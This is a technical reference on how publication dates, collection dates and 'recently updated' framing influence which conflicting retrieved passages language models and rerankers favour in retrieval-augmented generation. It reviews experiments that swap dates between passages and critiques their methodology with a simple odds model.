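# How Publication Dates and Claims of Being Up to Date Affect Which Retrieved Passages Language Models Believe

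## What dates tell a language model, and how much they should count

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which uses them to answer a question. AI search engines work this way. The main attraction of RAG is that it can give a model information from after its training data ends. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions whose answers change within a year or less. It got 12.0% of them right from memory and 59.2% with Google results in its prompt.

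Retrieved documents often disagree, commonly because some are out of date. A date can help a model choose between them, but it can also mislead, since some facts never change and anyone can put a recent date on a false page.

### From search to answer

Imagine a town called Eastmere, and suppose someone asks who its mayor is. A council page from March 2022 names Dunne, and a newspaper article from March 2026 names Osei.

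The retriever first compares the question with every passage in the collection, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are, and keeps perhaps a hundred of the best matches. This comparison takes almost no account of time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match the question almost equally well. Dunne's page and Osei's article would too. Age counts at this stage only if an engineer builds it in. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) describes two earlier attempts: Li and Croft put document age into the ranking formula itself, and Gade and Jetcheva's TempRALM adds a score that favours passages dated near the time of the query. The date here is a number in a metadata field stored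 beside the text, and it affects the ranking through arithmetic.

The reranker, a slower model, then reorders the passages that the first search found. Many rerankers are now language models that read passages as text, so the simplest way to show them a date is to write it into the passage. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for rerankers, adds a timestamp to the end of each passage. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) puts "Published on:" and a date at the start.

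The top few passages in the new order go to the reader model, the language model that writes the answer. For years, this model mostly saw no dates. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, point out that RAG systems usually strip a web page down to its title and text before the model reads it. In their experiments, they restored the publication time as a line under the title. Vu and colleagues' prompt format, FreshPrompt, puts the date in a labelled field between the source and the title. Anthropic's commercial *Web search tool* returns a field called "page_age" with each result, which the documentation defines as when the site was last updated. A passage may also contain dates in its own text, such as "Osei, who took office last May".

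The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, often contains today's date. Without it, a model can only guess from its training data and the passages whether March 2026 is last week or long ago. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Claude apps' prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the current date and time, puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at January 2026, and lists "the current status of elected officials" as something the model may have out of date. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface do not get this prompt.

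System prompts occasionally name the current office-holder too. In April 2026, Simon Willison compared successive versions of Claude's system prompt on his weblog and found that the one for Claude 4.6 said Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for 4.7, which had more recent training data. A fact that an operator writes into a system prompt has no publication date to check, and a statement about who holds an office becomes outdated when someone new takes over.

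### The several dates of one page

"The date of a page" can mean quite different things.

| Term | Meaning | Example from Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | The date on which a passage says it came out | The article bears the line "10 March 2026" |
| Revision date | The date on which someone wrote this version of the text | An editor gave the council page its present wording on 2 March 2022 |
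| Collection date | The date on which a crawler or tool fetched a copy | A crawler saved the council page on 1 December 2026 |
| Question date | The point in time that the question concerns | "Who was mayor in 2023?" concerns 2023, whenever someone types it |
| Validity period | The span during which a statement holds | "Dunne is mayor" holds from May 2019 to May 2025 |

The collection date causes the most trouble, because it can be very recent without indicating how old the content is. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, give the real example of the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. A Wikipedia revision of 30 August 2024 lists his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a revision of 8 July 2025 lists the Boston Bruins. If a tool downloads the 2024 revision on 16 July 2025, the copy is stamped July 2025 but still lists Columbus.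 The older text can even get the later stamp, as when a tool fetches an old mirror site today and uses a copy of the current page that it saved yesterday. Oh and colleagues identify collection-date fields in two web-crawling services, Diffbot and Firecrawl, but add that this does not establish how often the values end up in a model's prompt.

A reader needs to know the validity period of each passage's statement. The right passage is the one whose statement is true at the question date, and every other date in the table is only evidence about that. An and colleagues built their benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores start and end times for many facts. In Wikidata, for example, Cristiano Ronaldo's membership of Juventus ends before his membership of Al Nassr begins. An ordinary web page has no such end time. Its publication date indicates roughly when its statement was true,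 if it ever was, but not how long it stayed true.

The question date is also often implicit. An and colleagues wrote each question in two forms. One has an explicit marker ("Who is the most recent person to lead" a club as head coach). In the other, only the present tense indicates that the answer should be the current coach.

A date cue is anything in the prompt that indicates how recent a passage is, even if it contains no date. One kind is update framing, which presents a claim as the replacement for an older one, as in "As of this year, Osei has replaced Dunne as mayor." The writer of a passage can add such a sentence without access to any metadata. Milder cues can appear unintentionally. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses templates meant to be neutral to compare how far models trust users and documents.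 In one example prompt, the user's claim ends with "from what I recall" and the document's with "according to recent findings", so the two differ in apparent freshness as well as in source.

### Newest and last

In this field, "recency bias" referred to position in the prompt before anyone applied it to publication dates. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) uses the term for GPT-3's tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After four worked examples, two labelled positive and then two labelled negative, the model strongly favoured "negative".

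Li and colleagues also use "recency bias" to mean a preference for text near the end of the prompt. When they moved the document's claim from first place to second, right before a commonsense question, its median share of the influence on the answer across 27 models rose from 21.7% to 35.8%. The share for the user's claim, now further from the question, fell from 29.1% to 19.9%. Fang and colleagues instead use the phrase to mean a preference for newer dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, uses it to mean better scores on questions about recent law. With web search on, questions about dates after October 2014 scored roughly 0.20 to 0.24 points higher than questions about earlier dates; without it, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

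Below, "recency preference" means a tendency to follow, or rank higher, the passage that appears to have the more recent date, and "position" means where a passage is placed in the prompt.

A preference for the newest date is easy to confuse with a preference for the last passage, because system builders often put the newest passage last. FreshPrompt sorts its evidence from oldest to newest so that the model will attend to recent items. In that arrangement, both preferences lead to the same answers. Vu and colleagues tested the effect of order separately by removing the date field and other labels and rearranging the remaining text snippets. GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the snippets in order of time, 74.0% in the search engine's order (best result last) and 72.4% in random order. The gap between time order and search order is only four questions on a 500-question test, so sorting by date made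 little difference here.

Position does not always favour the last passage, either. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document, and ran every pair in both orders. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, averaging 82.5% compared with 71.4% when it came second, and between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers flipped when only the order changed. Because the direction of the effect varies with the models and the material, a researcher cannot correct for position by subtracting a standard bonus for coming last.

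It is unclear how much position matters outside the laboratory. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that it had only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval pipelines. For more than 60% of queries, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage, and a bad position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as useful ones. But in an experiment with two conflicting passages, position can outweigh the date. Experimenters can correct for this by running both orders. Chiang and Lee query the model twice for each pair and record no usable answer if its answer changes with the order, while Oh and colleagues average over the two orders.

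### When a newer date deserves weight

Suppose position has no effect, and the reader has a 2022 page that names Dunne as the office holder and a 2026 page that names Osei. Either the office changed hands between those dates or at least one page was wrong when it was published. How likely is the newer page to have the right name?

A simple model, made for this reference and not a finding from the literature, illustrates how much dates should count. In it, two passages written D years apart disagree about a fact. The fact changes at a rate of r per year and never changes back. The older passage was accurate when written with probability a_o, and the newer one with probability a_n. Their errors are independent and never happen to match the truth.

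The chance that the fact stays the same for D years is k = exp(−rD). The older passage is still right only if it was accurate to begin with and nothing has changed since, which has probability a_o k. There are then two ways for exactly one passage to be right:

- The newer is right and the older is not, with probability a_n(1 − a_o k).
- The older is right and the newer is not, with probability a_o k(1 − a_n).

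Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the newer rather than the older passage is right now:

**odds = a_n(1 − a_o k) / (a_o k(1 − a_n))**

The time since the newer passage appeared does not affect the comparison, because a later change would make both answers wrong. The values below assume a gap of four years between the passages and an older source that is accurate 90% of the time.

| Kind of fact | Rate r | Accuracy of the newer source | Chance that the newer passage is the right one |
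|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor's birthplace | 0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| A fact that changes about once a century | 0.01 | 0.9 | about 58% |
| The mayor's name, changing about every four years | 0.25 | 0.9 | about 95% |
| The mayor's name, from a poor newer source | 0.25 | 0.2 | about 34% |

These probabilities apply only if one of the two answers is right, and both may be wrong. With the poor newer source, both being wrong is the most likely outcome. If wrong passages never agree with each other, neither name is right in about 57% of such disagreements on the day the newer passage appears.

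The first three rows differ only in how fast the fact changes, yet the newer passage goes from about a 50% chance of being right to near certainty. The right weight for a date therefore depends on the question, so a fixed bonus for newness will help on some questions and hurt on others. An and colleagues found this pattern when they scored rerankers by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as correct passages move towards the top. On facts that change, TempRALM, which has a built-in recency score, beat their base reranker by 15.4 points (77.8 against 62.4). On facts that do not change, it scored 20.6 points lower (40.3 against 60.9).

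Some systems already make a rough guess at r. Vu and colleagues sort questions into never-changing, slow-changing (over several years) and fast-changing (within a year or less). *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval* describes a router that labels each question as current, historical or timeless before deciding how to search. Anthropic says that Claude searches the web for prices, scores and facts about people or products that may have changed, and answers directly on mathematics and established facts. These approaches sort questions into categories instead of estimating a rate, and some questions don't fit their category. One of Vu and colleagues' never-changing questions is whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. The novel entered the public domain in 2023 and will stay there, but a page from 2020 that answered "no" was correct when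 it appeared.

The last row of the table also shows that how much a date should count depends on the reliability of its source. The newer passage should be preferred only when a_n is greater than a_o k, that is, when the newer source is more likely to be right than the older one is to still be right. A newer source with 20% accuracy meets this condition against a 90% source from four years earlier only if the fact changes more often than about once every 2.7 years. For a mayor, at one change every four years, the gap between the pages would have to exceed six years.

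Publishers also set the dates on their own web pages, and Fang and colleagues note that fixing a typo or adjusting the layout is enough to reset a "Last updated on" stamp. Suppose the newer of two equally reliable pages is really a 2022 text with a 2026 stamp. Using the stamps, the formula returns 95% for the mayor's name, but the true age gap is zero, so the figure should be 50%.

The model is crude in other ways. Real mayors leave at elections, not at a constant rate, so if no election fell between March 2022 and March 2026, the disagreement would suggest an error or a resignation. Former mayors sometimes return to office. Newer pages copy older ones, so their errors are not independent. The formula also assumes a question about the present. If the question is "Who was mayor in March 2022?" and the sources are equally good, the older page has the 95% probability, and a reader that picks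 the newest name will usually be wrong.

Even so, under the model, "recency bias" can be defined as a stronger preference for the newer passage than the date justifies for the question asked. A reader that has to pick one answer will be right most often if it takes the newer passage whenever the odds favour it, even at 58%, so always choosing the mayor named in the newer passage is not a sign of bias. The reader is biased if it follows the newer passage against the odds, or treats 58% as if it were 95%. It is also biased if it uses dates to decide where the mayor was born, although between equally good sources this doesn't lower accuracy on average, because any rule would be right half the time. The bias does harm when the older source is the better one, or when somebody notices that a new date is enough to get a passage believed.

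By this definition, answers that change when researchers swap two dates are evidence of a recency preference. Most of the models that Chiang and Lee tested changed their answers in this way. To call the preference a bias, one also has to know how fast the facts in the questions change and how good the sources are.

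## Experiments that swap publication dates between conflicting passages

In 2024, Chiang and Lee tested whether a publication date alone can change a model's answer. They gave a model a yes/no question and two web pages, one supporting yes and the other no. One page was dated 2020-04-01 and the other 2024-04-01. They then swapped the dates and asked again, keeping the titles and texts the same, so a consistent shift in the answers must come from the dates. They tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, four of Meta's Llama models, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2.

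### How the test worked

The main set has 125 questions about things that do not exist, so a model has no earlier knowledge of them. One asks whether the "PantheraX genome project" has edited leopards' genes to prevent a genetic disease. GPT-4 wrote the questions and, for each one, two pages of about 500 words. It was instructed to add convincing technical detail and leave out specific dates, so the added date line is the only explicit clue to a page's age.

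The other set has 355 real controversies from ConflictingQA, a dataset from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024). Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contentious questions on topics from pharmacology to philosophy, then searched Google for statements of both answers. From each page they kept the most relevant stretch of text, and two language models had to agree on which side it took. They left out web addresses and publication dates. In their tests, models favoured the passage that was more relevant to the question, and features such as scientific references had little effect. Chiang and Lee drew one passage at random for each side and added the dates.

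They measured the flip ratio, which is the share of questions whose answer changes when the pages swap dates. They also measured the share of questions that the model answers with No, which should rise when the No page gets the newer date. Answers of "inconclusive" and answers that depend on the order of the pages both count as "not No".

They used McNemar's test to check whether the changes in answers could be due to chance. The test leaves out questions whose answers stayed the same and compares how many answers changed from No to something else with how many changed the opposite way. If the dates had no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

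The flip ratio is hard to interpret without this test, especially when models explain their answers. Chiang and Lee sampled those explanations at a setting that lets them vary from run to run, so some answers change by chance. However, the test does not count changes between Yes and inconclusive. When Claude 3 Sonnet explained its answers without being given today's date, 42.4% of them flipped, but it answered No to only 1.6% of questions under one arrangement and 0.8% under the other. Nearly all of its changes were therefore between Yes and inconclusive.

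### How far the answers moved

GPT-4-turbo showed one of the clearest effects of swapping the dates. When its prompt gave today's date as 30 April 2024 and told it to reply with only Yes or No, it answered No to 116 of the invented questions (92.8%) if the No page was newer, and to 25 (20.0%) if the No page was older. In all, 97 answers changed, so at most three can have changed from No to something else when the No page became the newer one. Without today's date in the prompt, the effect was weaker, with No answers to 76.0% of the questions when the No page was newer and 42.4% when it was older.

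Publication dates barely affected Claude 3 Haiku's answers unless it was also given today's date. Without today's date, Haiku answered No 96.8% of the time when the No page was newer and 98.4% when it was older. With it, the figures were 100% and 82.4%. The reason is unclear, since both publication dates are visible either way. April 2024 falls after the end of every tested model's training data, so without a current date the newer page may seem to come from the future. The sentence giving today's date may instead signal that time is relevant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

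The dates hardly affected the two Llama 2 models' direct answers, but this is weak evidence that the models ignored dates. The smaller one never answered No, and the larger one answered No at least 96.8% of the time whatever the dates were. Such fixed answers leave little room for a preference to show. When the models could explain their answers and were given today's date, all eight shifted significantly towards the newer page, including both Llama 2 models.

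The models' explanations often mention the dates. Chiang and Lee searched them for "2020" or "2024" and found at least one of the two in 32.8% of Llama 3 8B's responses and 93.6% of GPT-4-turbo's. Because the search counted either year, these figures are upper limits on how often a model cited the newer one. Many responses explicitly mentioned relying on the more up-to-date source.

On the real controversies the effect was much smaller. GPT-4-turbo, answering directly with today's date, said No 52.4% of the time when the No page was newer and 39.4% when it was older. The gap is 13 percentage points, compared with 73 for the invented questions. When it explained its answers, the gap was under three points. (Chiang and Lee left the Claude models out of this part to save money.)

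They suggest that models already have views on real controversies. The questions and passages may also explain some of the difference. One ConflictingQA question is whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, and a page from 2024 has no obvious advantage in answering it. Real passages also contain clues to their age. One of Wan and colleagues' examples, about the sweetener aspartame, mentions a cancer-agency listing due "in July", which places it in 2023 even if the date line is changed.

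### Whether the newer page deserved to win

For some of the invented questions, following the newer page is sensible. If a 2020 page says the PantheraX project has not succeeded and a 2024 page says it has, the project may have succeeded in between, so both pages could have been right when they appeared and the current answer would be yes.

With the dates swapped, the 2020 page reports a success and the 2024 page denies it. A success in 2020 would still be a fact in 2024, so one of the pages must have been wrong from the start. The 2024 page may still deserve some extra trust, because its writer could have seen later evidence. On questions like this, a model that used dates well would therefore react more strongly to a newer yes than to a newer no. Chiang and Lee pool all their questions, so their figures don't show whether any model did this.

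Their other examples differ in how likely the answer is to change over time. One asks whether an animal called the Giant Forest Skink is critically endangered, a status it could gain or lose. Another asks whether a dental implant can regenerate tooth enamel, and that answer should stay the same unless the manufacturer changes the product.

Even if a model reversed every answer when the dates were swapped, this would not prove a bias, because under the odds model in the previous section the newer page may be the better choice every time. To show a bias, an experimenter has to create cases in which the older page is more likely to be right. Chiang and Lee use invented questions that have no correct answers, and they call it "debatable" which behaviour is desirable.

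Their design has two other limitations. The dates in every pair are exactly four years apart, so the results do not show whether a difference of four days would have had the same effect. The design also omits pairs in which both pages have the same date or no date. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether a newer date makes the model more likely to believe a page or an older date makes it less likely to.

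An effect in a swap test doesn't show that a model is reasoning about age. Chiang and Lee also gave models screenshots of the pages and swapped a styled layout for a plain one. Claude 3 Haiku answered No 79.2% of the time when the page supporting No had the styled layout and 10.4% when it had the plain one. Layout changed Haiku's answers far more than dates did, though layout is a poor guide to whether a page is right.

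### Tests on newer models

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), of the software company Sprinklr, ran the closest newer test in *What Gets Cited*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of product reviews that differed only in their timestamps, and recorded which review each model cited first. They ran every pair in both orders. Unlike Chiang and Lee, they also compared a dated review with an undated one.

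| Pair of reviews | Odds that the model cites the first-named review first, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Dated 2026 against dated 2019 | 14.4 to over 10,000 |
| Undated against dated 2019 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Dated 2026 against undated | 1.2 to 13.0 |

The last two comparisons reached statistical significance in only two or three of the six models. If each page's date helped or hurt it independently, the product of the two smaller effects should roughly equal the large one. For GPT-5.2 the product is about 3, but the measured odds are over 10,000. Odds this extreme are imprecise because they mean only that the model almost always made the same choice. Even so, the effect seems to come mainly from having two dates to compare, and an undated page is at little disadvantage.

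This only partly repeats the 2024 experiment. The reviews do not contradict each other, and a model can cite a page first without believing it over another. A newer review is also a reasonable choice for someone who wants current prices.

A proper repeat would also have to control the current date given to the model more carefully than was possible in 2024. Chiang and Lee could not check whether the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude were adding the date without showing it, so their "no date" condition may have included one. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), OpenAI's servers give GPT-5.1, a later model, the current date even when the developer leaves the system prompt empty. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports a similar problem with Llama 3.1, a downloadable model whose official prompt template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. If an experimenter used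 that template unchanged, pages from 2026 would be dated later than the current date in the prompt.

Newer models may not behave like the old ones. In a preliminary experiment, Chiang and Lee trained Tulu on about 1,270 pairs of responses, rewarding those that took dates and sources into account. Afterwards, Tulu was more sensitive to both. If so little training can change this behaviour, it may well differ between different companies' models, or between versions of the same model.

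### Dates compared with source labels

Chiang and Lee also swapped sources, labelling one page as coming from Wikipedia and the other from WordPress, a platform used mostly for personal blogs, and then exchanging the labels. For direct answers to the invented questions, the table shows how many percentage points the share of No answers changes when the No page gets the newer date or the Wikipedia label.

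| Model | Newer date, today's date not given | Newer date, today's date given | Wikipedia web address | Wikipedia name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 33.6 | 72.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.4 | 72.8 | −8.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 3.2 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.6 | 66.4 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
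| Llama 3 70B | 12.0 | 44.8 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

Source labels had little effect, and sometimes they made the models more likely to believe the less reliable source. Replacing the original pair of sources with CNN and Natural News, a site known for fake news, gave similar results. When asked directly, the models named Wikipedia as the more trustworthy site, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the results.

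But the contrast in the table depends a lot on whether the prompt states today's date. The source prompt that Chiang and Lee print does not, so it is fairer to compare its results with the first column of figures. By that comparison, GPT-4-turbo still reacts much more to dates than to sources. Llama 3 8B reacts about equally to a newer date and to the name Wikipedia, and Tulu reacts more to a Wikipedia address than to a newer date.

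*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) later found more orderly source preferences. It gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in a pair disagreed on one value, such as a date of birth, and each came from an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals of either kind. But printing a social media user's table twice was enough to make all 13 models favour it over the government's.

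Several differences in design could explain why sources mattered here but not in the 2024 study. Schuster and colleagues measured how far a label shifts the probability that a model assigns to an answer, compared with the same tables without labels. A shift from 30% to 40% counts as an effect in their study but would not change an answer in Chiang and Lee's. Their tables also contain almost no evidence except the label, whereas a 500-word page contains many arguments. Finally, a government registry seems to differ more from a stranger on social media than Wikipedia does from WordPress.

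Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found strong source preferences in several of the 12 models they tested. They attached the names of different outlets to news stories with the same content and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Models could answer that question by judging the outlet, so the result is weaker evidence about which claim a model would believe. The form of the label also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it saw the outlet's X handle.

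Neither study varies publication dates. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) come closer in *What Counts as Evidence?*, which tests the effects of source and time on the same 13 models. In their fictional scenarios, two observers give conflicting reports. One test swapped the observers' track records, so that the one who had been right in seven of eight earlier reports had now been right in only four, and vice versa. Another changed when the reported events happened. They measured each effect as the percentage-point change in how often the model chose a given answer.

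| Model | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.0 | 44.2 |

Time had the larger effect in eight of the 12 models with results for both, mostly the smaller ones. Qwen3.8 27B repeated the 2024 pattern exactly, identifying the more reliable observer 99.5% of the time and then ignoring the difference. Zhang and colleagues raised the effect of track records on a related model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 1.0 to 25.6 points just by restating the facts before the question. The effect reached 64.4 points when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. A cue with little effect in one prompt can thus have a large effect in another, as today's date did for Haiku. Event time differs from publication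 date, however, because a later event can change the state of affairs, while a later publication may only repeat an old claim.

Two other studies bear on the comparison less directly. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found that seven small models followed newer evidence more consistently than notes about reliability. But the newer evidence was always correct in their tests, and one of their two signs of unreliability was a series of readings with half the values missing, which is less explicit than a timestamp. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) added timestamps and source labels to conflicting items at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which of the two raised accuracy by 28 to 54 percentage points.

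None of these experiments gives the weaker source the newer date. Suppose a government page is right 90% of the time when it is published, and a blog post written four years later contradicts it. Under the odds model, a reader should believe the blog about the name of a mayor, which changes about every four years, if the blog is right more than about 33% of the time. For a fact that changes once a century, the blog would have to be right more than about 86% of the time. If the blog is right half the time, the reader should therefore believe it about the mayor but not about the slow-changing fact. A model that always follows the newer date, or always follows the government page, will make the wrong choice in one of the two cases.

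## Experiments on how dates change search rankings

The reranker determines which passages the reader model receives, so if it favours recent dates, a good old passage may never reach the reader. Fang and colleagues tested seven language models as rerankers by attaching invented dates to search results, and concluded that all seven have a recency bias. The rerankers that An and colleagues tested with their benchmark, *FRESCO*, seem to have the opposite fault, since they often rank outdated passages above current ones. Both results can be true, partly because each experiment proves less than it first appears to.

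### Adding invented dates to search results

Fang and colleagues took their queries from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors had graded passages for 53 of the 2021 queries and 76 of the 2022 ones. For each query, BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, retrieved 100 passages, and a language model reranked them. The prompt came from an earlier reranker, *RankZephyr* (2023). It was an instruction to rank the passages by relevance and did not mention dates.

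The experimenters then put a date at the start of each passage. The top passage in the reranked list got 1 January 1926, the second got 1 January 1927, and so on to 1 January 2025 for the last. The model reranked the dated list with the same prompt. If it ranked passages only by how recent they were, it would reverse the list.

The mean rank shift is the number of places a passage moves, up or down, averaged over all passages and queries. The top-ten year shift is the average year of the ten highest-ranked passages after the second run, minus the average before it.

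In a separate test, Fang and colleagues used pairs of passages that the assessors had given the same relevance grade. A model first chose which passage was more relevant. They then gave the chosen passage a date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025, and the model chose again with the passages in the same order. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the choice changed. To save money, they ran this test only on the four downloadable models and the 2021 queries.

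| Model | Mean rank shift, 2021 / 2022 queries | Top-ten year shift, 2021 / 2022 queries | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.58 / 3.75 | 3.24 / 2.97 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.07 / 2.31 | 1.32 / 1.86 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.82 / 2.00 | 1.30 / 1.40 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.00 / 5.28 | 3.91 / 4.78 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.61 / 2.42 | 2.80 / 2.18 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 / 3.69 | 2.05 / 2.79 | 12.1% |
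| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.92 / 2.27 | 0.82 / 1.46 | 8.9% |

The reversal rates are from the paper's 2026 revision, which added pairs with the highest relevance grade. The largest single move was 95 places, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the reranker.

The year shifts are small compared with the 90 years that a complete reversal of the list would produce. Each passage in the list is dated one year later than the one above it, so moving a single passage can account for a shift of 4.78 years in the top-ten average. For example, if the passage in 58th place (dated 1983) replaces the one in tenth place (dated 1935), the dates in the top ten rise by 48 years in total, or 4.8 years on average. Even in the most extreme case, Llama 3 8B on the 2022 queries, the average date in the top ten only moved from mid-1930 to 1935.

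A preference for the newer date would not necessarily be a bias here either. The dates in the pairwise test are 45 years apart, and if two sources that far apart, each 90% accurate when written, disagreed about a fact that changes about once a century, the newer one would be right about 87% of the time under the odds model. But the passages in Fang and colleagues' pairs do not necessarily disagree about anything, and the results do not separate queries about changing facts from other queries.

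### What reshuffling alone would do

A more serious problem is that the design would produce much the same results if the dates had no effect and the second run merely reshuffled the passages. (This criticism is this reference's own analysis and does not come from the literature.)

Before the second run, the top ten passages have the ten oldest dates and the bottom ten have the ten newest. Any passage that enters the top ten has a newer date than the one it replaces, so the top-ten year shift cannot be negative. Fang and colleagues note that the top of the list starts with the lowest possible average year, but they take any positive shift as a sign that the model favours newer passages. The shift would also be positive if passages moved into the top ten for any other reason.

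Their significance tests only check whether the average shift differs from zero, so they can't show what caused it. The mean rank shift and the top-ten year shift can't be negative, so both will pass the test if passages move with any regularity.

Even if a model ignores dates, a small amount of random reshuffling could make the top ten passages newer by an amount within the measured range. Suppose each place in the list has a 5% chance of ending up with a passage drawn at random from all 100. The average date in the whole list is 45 years later than in the top ten, so the top ten would become 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 years newer, compared with a measured range of 0.82 to 4.78. The second ten would become 1.75 years newer, the middle would hardly change, and the last ten would become 2.25 years older.

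Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they compare to a seesaw and treat as further evidence that the dates mattered. But the second run only rearranges the same 100 dates, so the shifts of the ten groups must add up to zero, and the rest must become older overall if the top becomes newer.

Llama 3 8B moved passages an average of 5.28 places on the 2022 queries. Random moves of the same average size would make the top ten about seven years newer, more than the 4.78 years measured. Real reshuffling probably happens mostly between neighbouring passages, which would change the top ten less. These figures therefore cannot establish whether the dates had an effect.

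There are two reasons to expect some reshuffling. Fang and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, but the second prompt contained extra text, and even irrelevant text can change a close decision. The description of the procedure also implies that the second run started from the order the first had produced, whereas the first started from the BM25 order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that rerankers of this type give inconsistent rankings when only the starting order of the candidates changes.

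A second run can also raise relevant passages that the first run left too low. The models in this experiment saw only ten passages at a time, through a window that moved along the list in overlapping steps. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) describes many relevant passages as "trapped" near their starting places after one such run. In *RankVicuna* (2023), extra runs without any dates soon stopped improving ranking quality much, but passages of similar relevance can still change places while quality stays level.

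The window also helps to explain the move of 95 places. It normally starts at the bottom of the list and moves up, so a passage can rise almost the whole way in one run but fall by at most nine places. If Fang and colleagues used it this way, the move of 95 places must have been a rise from 96th place or lower. Every passage that low had a date of 2021 or later, so the passage that moved furthest was bound to have a recent date.

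The pairwise test has a similar flaw. The old date always goes to the passage the model preferred, so if any small change to the prompt would have flipped the choice, the flip still counts as a reversal in favour of the newer date. All four models reversed their choices least often on pairs of irrelevant passages. Dates may matter more when both passages are useful, or those may be the pairs where the choice is closest.

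On the other hand, the test could underestimate the effect of dates. The passages stayed in the same order, so a model that always picked the first one would have a reversal rate of zero.

Instability could also explain the differences between models. Fang and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more resistant to recency bias, but larger models may just rank more consistently after any change to the prompt.

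### Controls, and newer models

The experiment lacks a control run in which every passage gets the same date. Any movement in that run would come from the extra text and the repeated ranking. A third run could reverse the dates, giving 2025 to the top passage and 1926 to the last. If models favour newer dates, passages should move most when the dates oppose the original order and least when they support it. If dates have no effect, the movement should be the same in all three runs. For pairs, the experimenter could give the newer date to the preferred passage half the time and compare how often the model reverses its preference in each case.

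The 2026 revision of Fang and colleagues' paper adds no control of this kind, though it lists the size of the gap between dates and the cause of the preference as subjects for future work. No later study of search rerankers appears to include such a control.

A baseline matters because models can be sensitive to any change in the prompt. In *Dating the Model*, other small changes to the system prompt made accuracy vary as much as changing the date did. *The Date You Didn't Set* includes a simple check of the kind missing here. It used GPT-5.4 to compare answers that a model had written under different dates, and also to compare 12 pairs of identical answers. GPT-5.4 picked no winner in any of the identical pairs, which makes the winners it picked elsewhere easier to interpret.

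*The Silent Judge* (2025) comes closest to the reversed-date control, although it tests models that judge answers instead of search results. It labelled one answer in each pair "NEW (2025)" and the other "OLD (1950)", then swapped the labels. Because each answer gets both labels, random changes in a model's choices should cancel out. On LitBench, a collection of creative writing, the swap moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the answer labelled new, and Gemini's by 4. The models' explanations referred to qualities such as clarity and fluency, but not to the label.

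Given this and the swap experiments in the previous section, Fang and colleagues probably measured a real recency preference mixed with instability. Their data can't show how much of the measured effect came from each.

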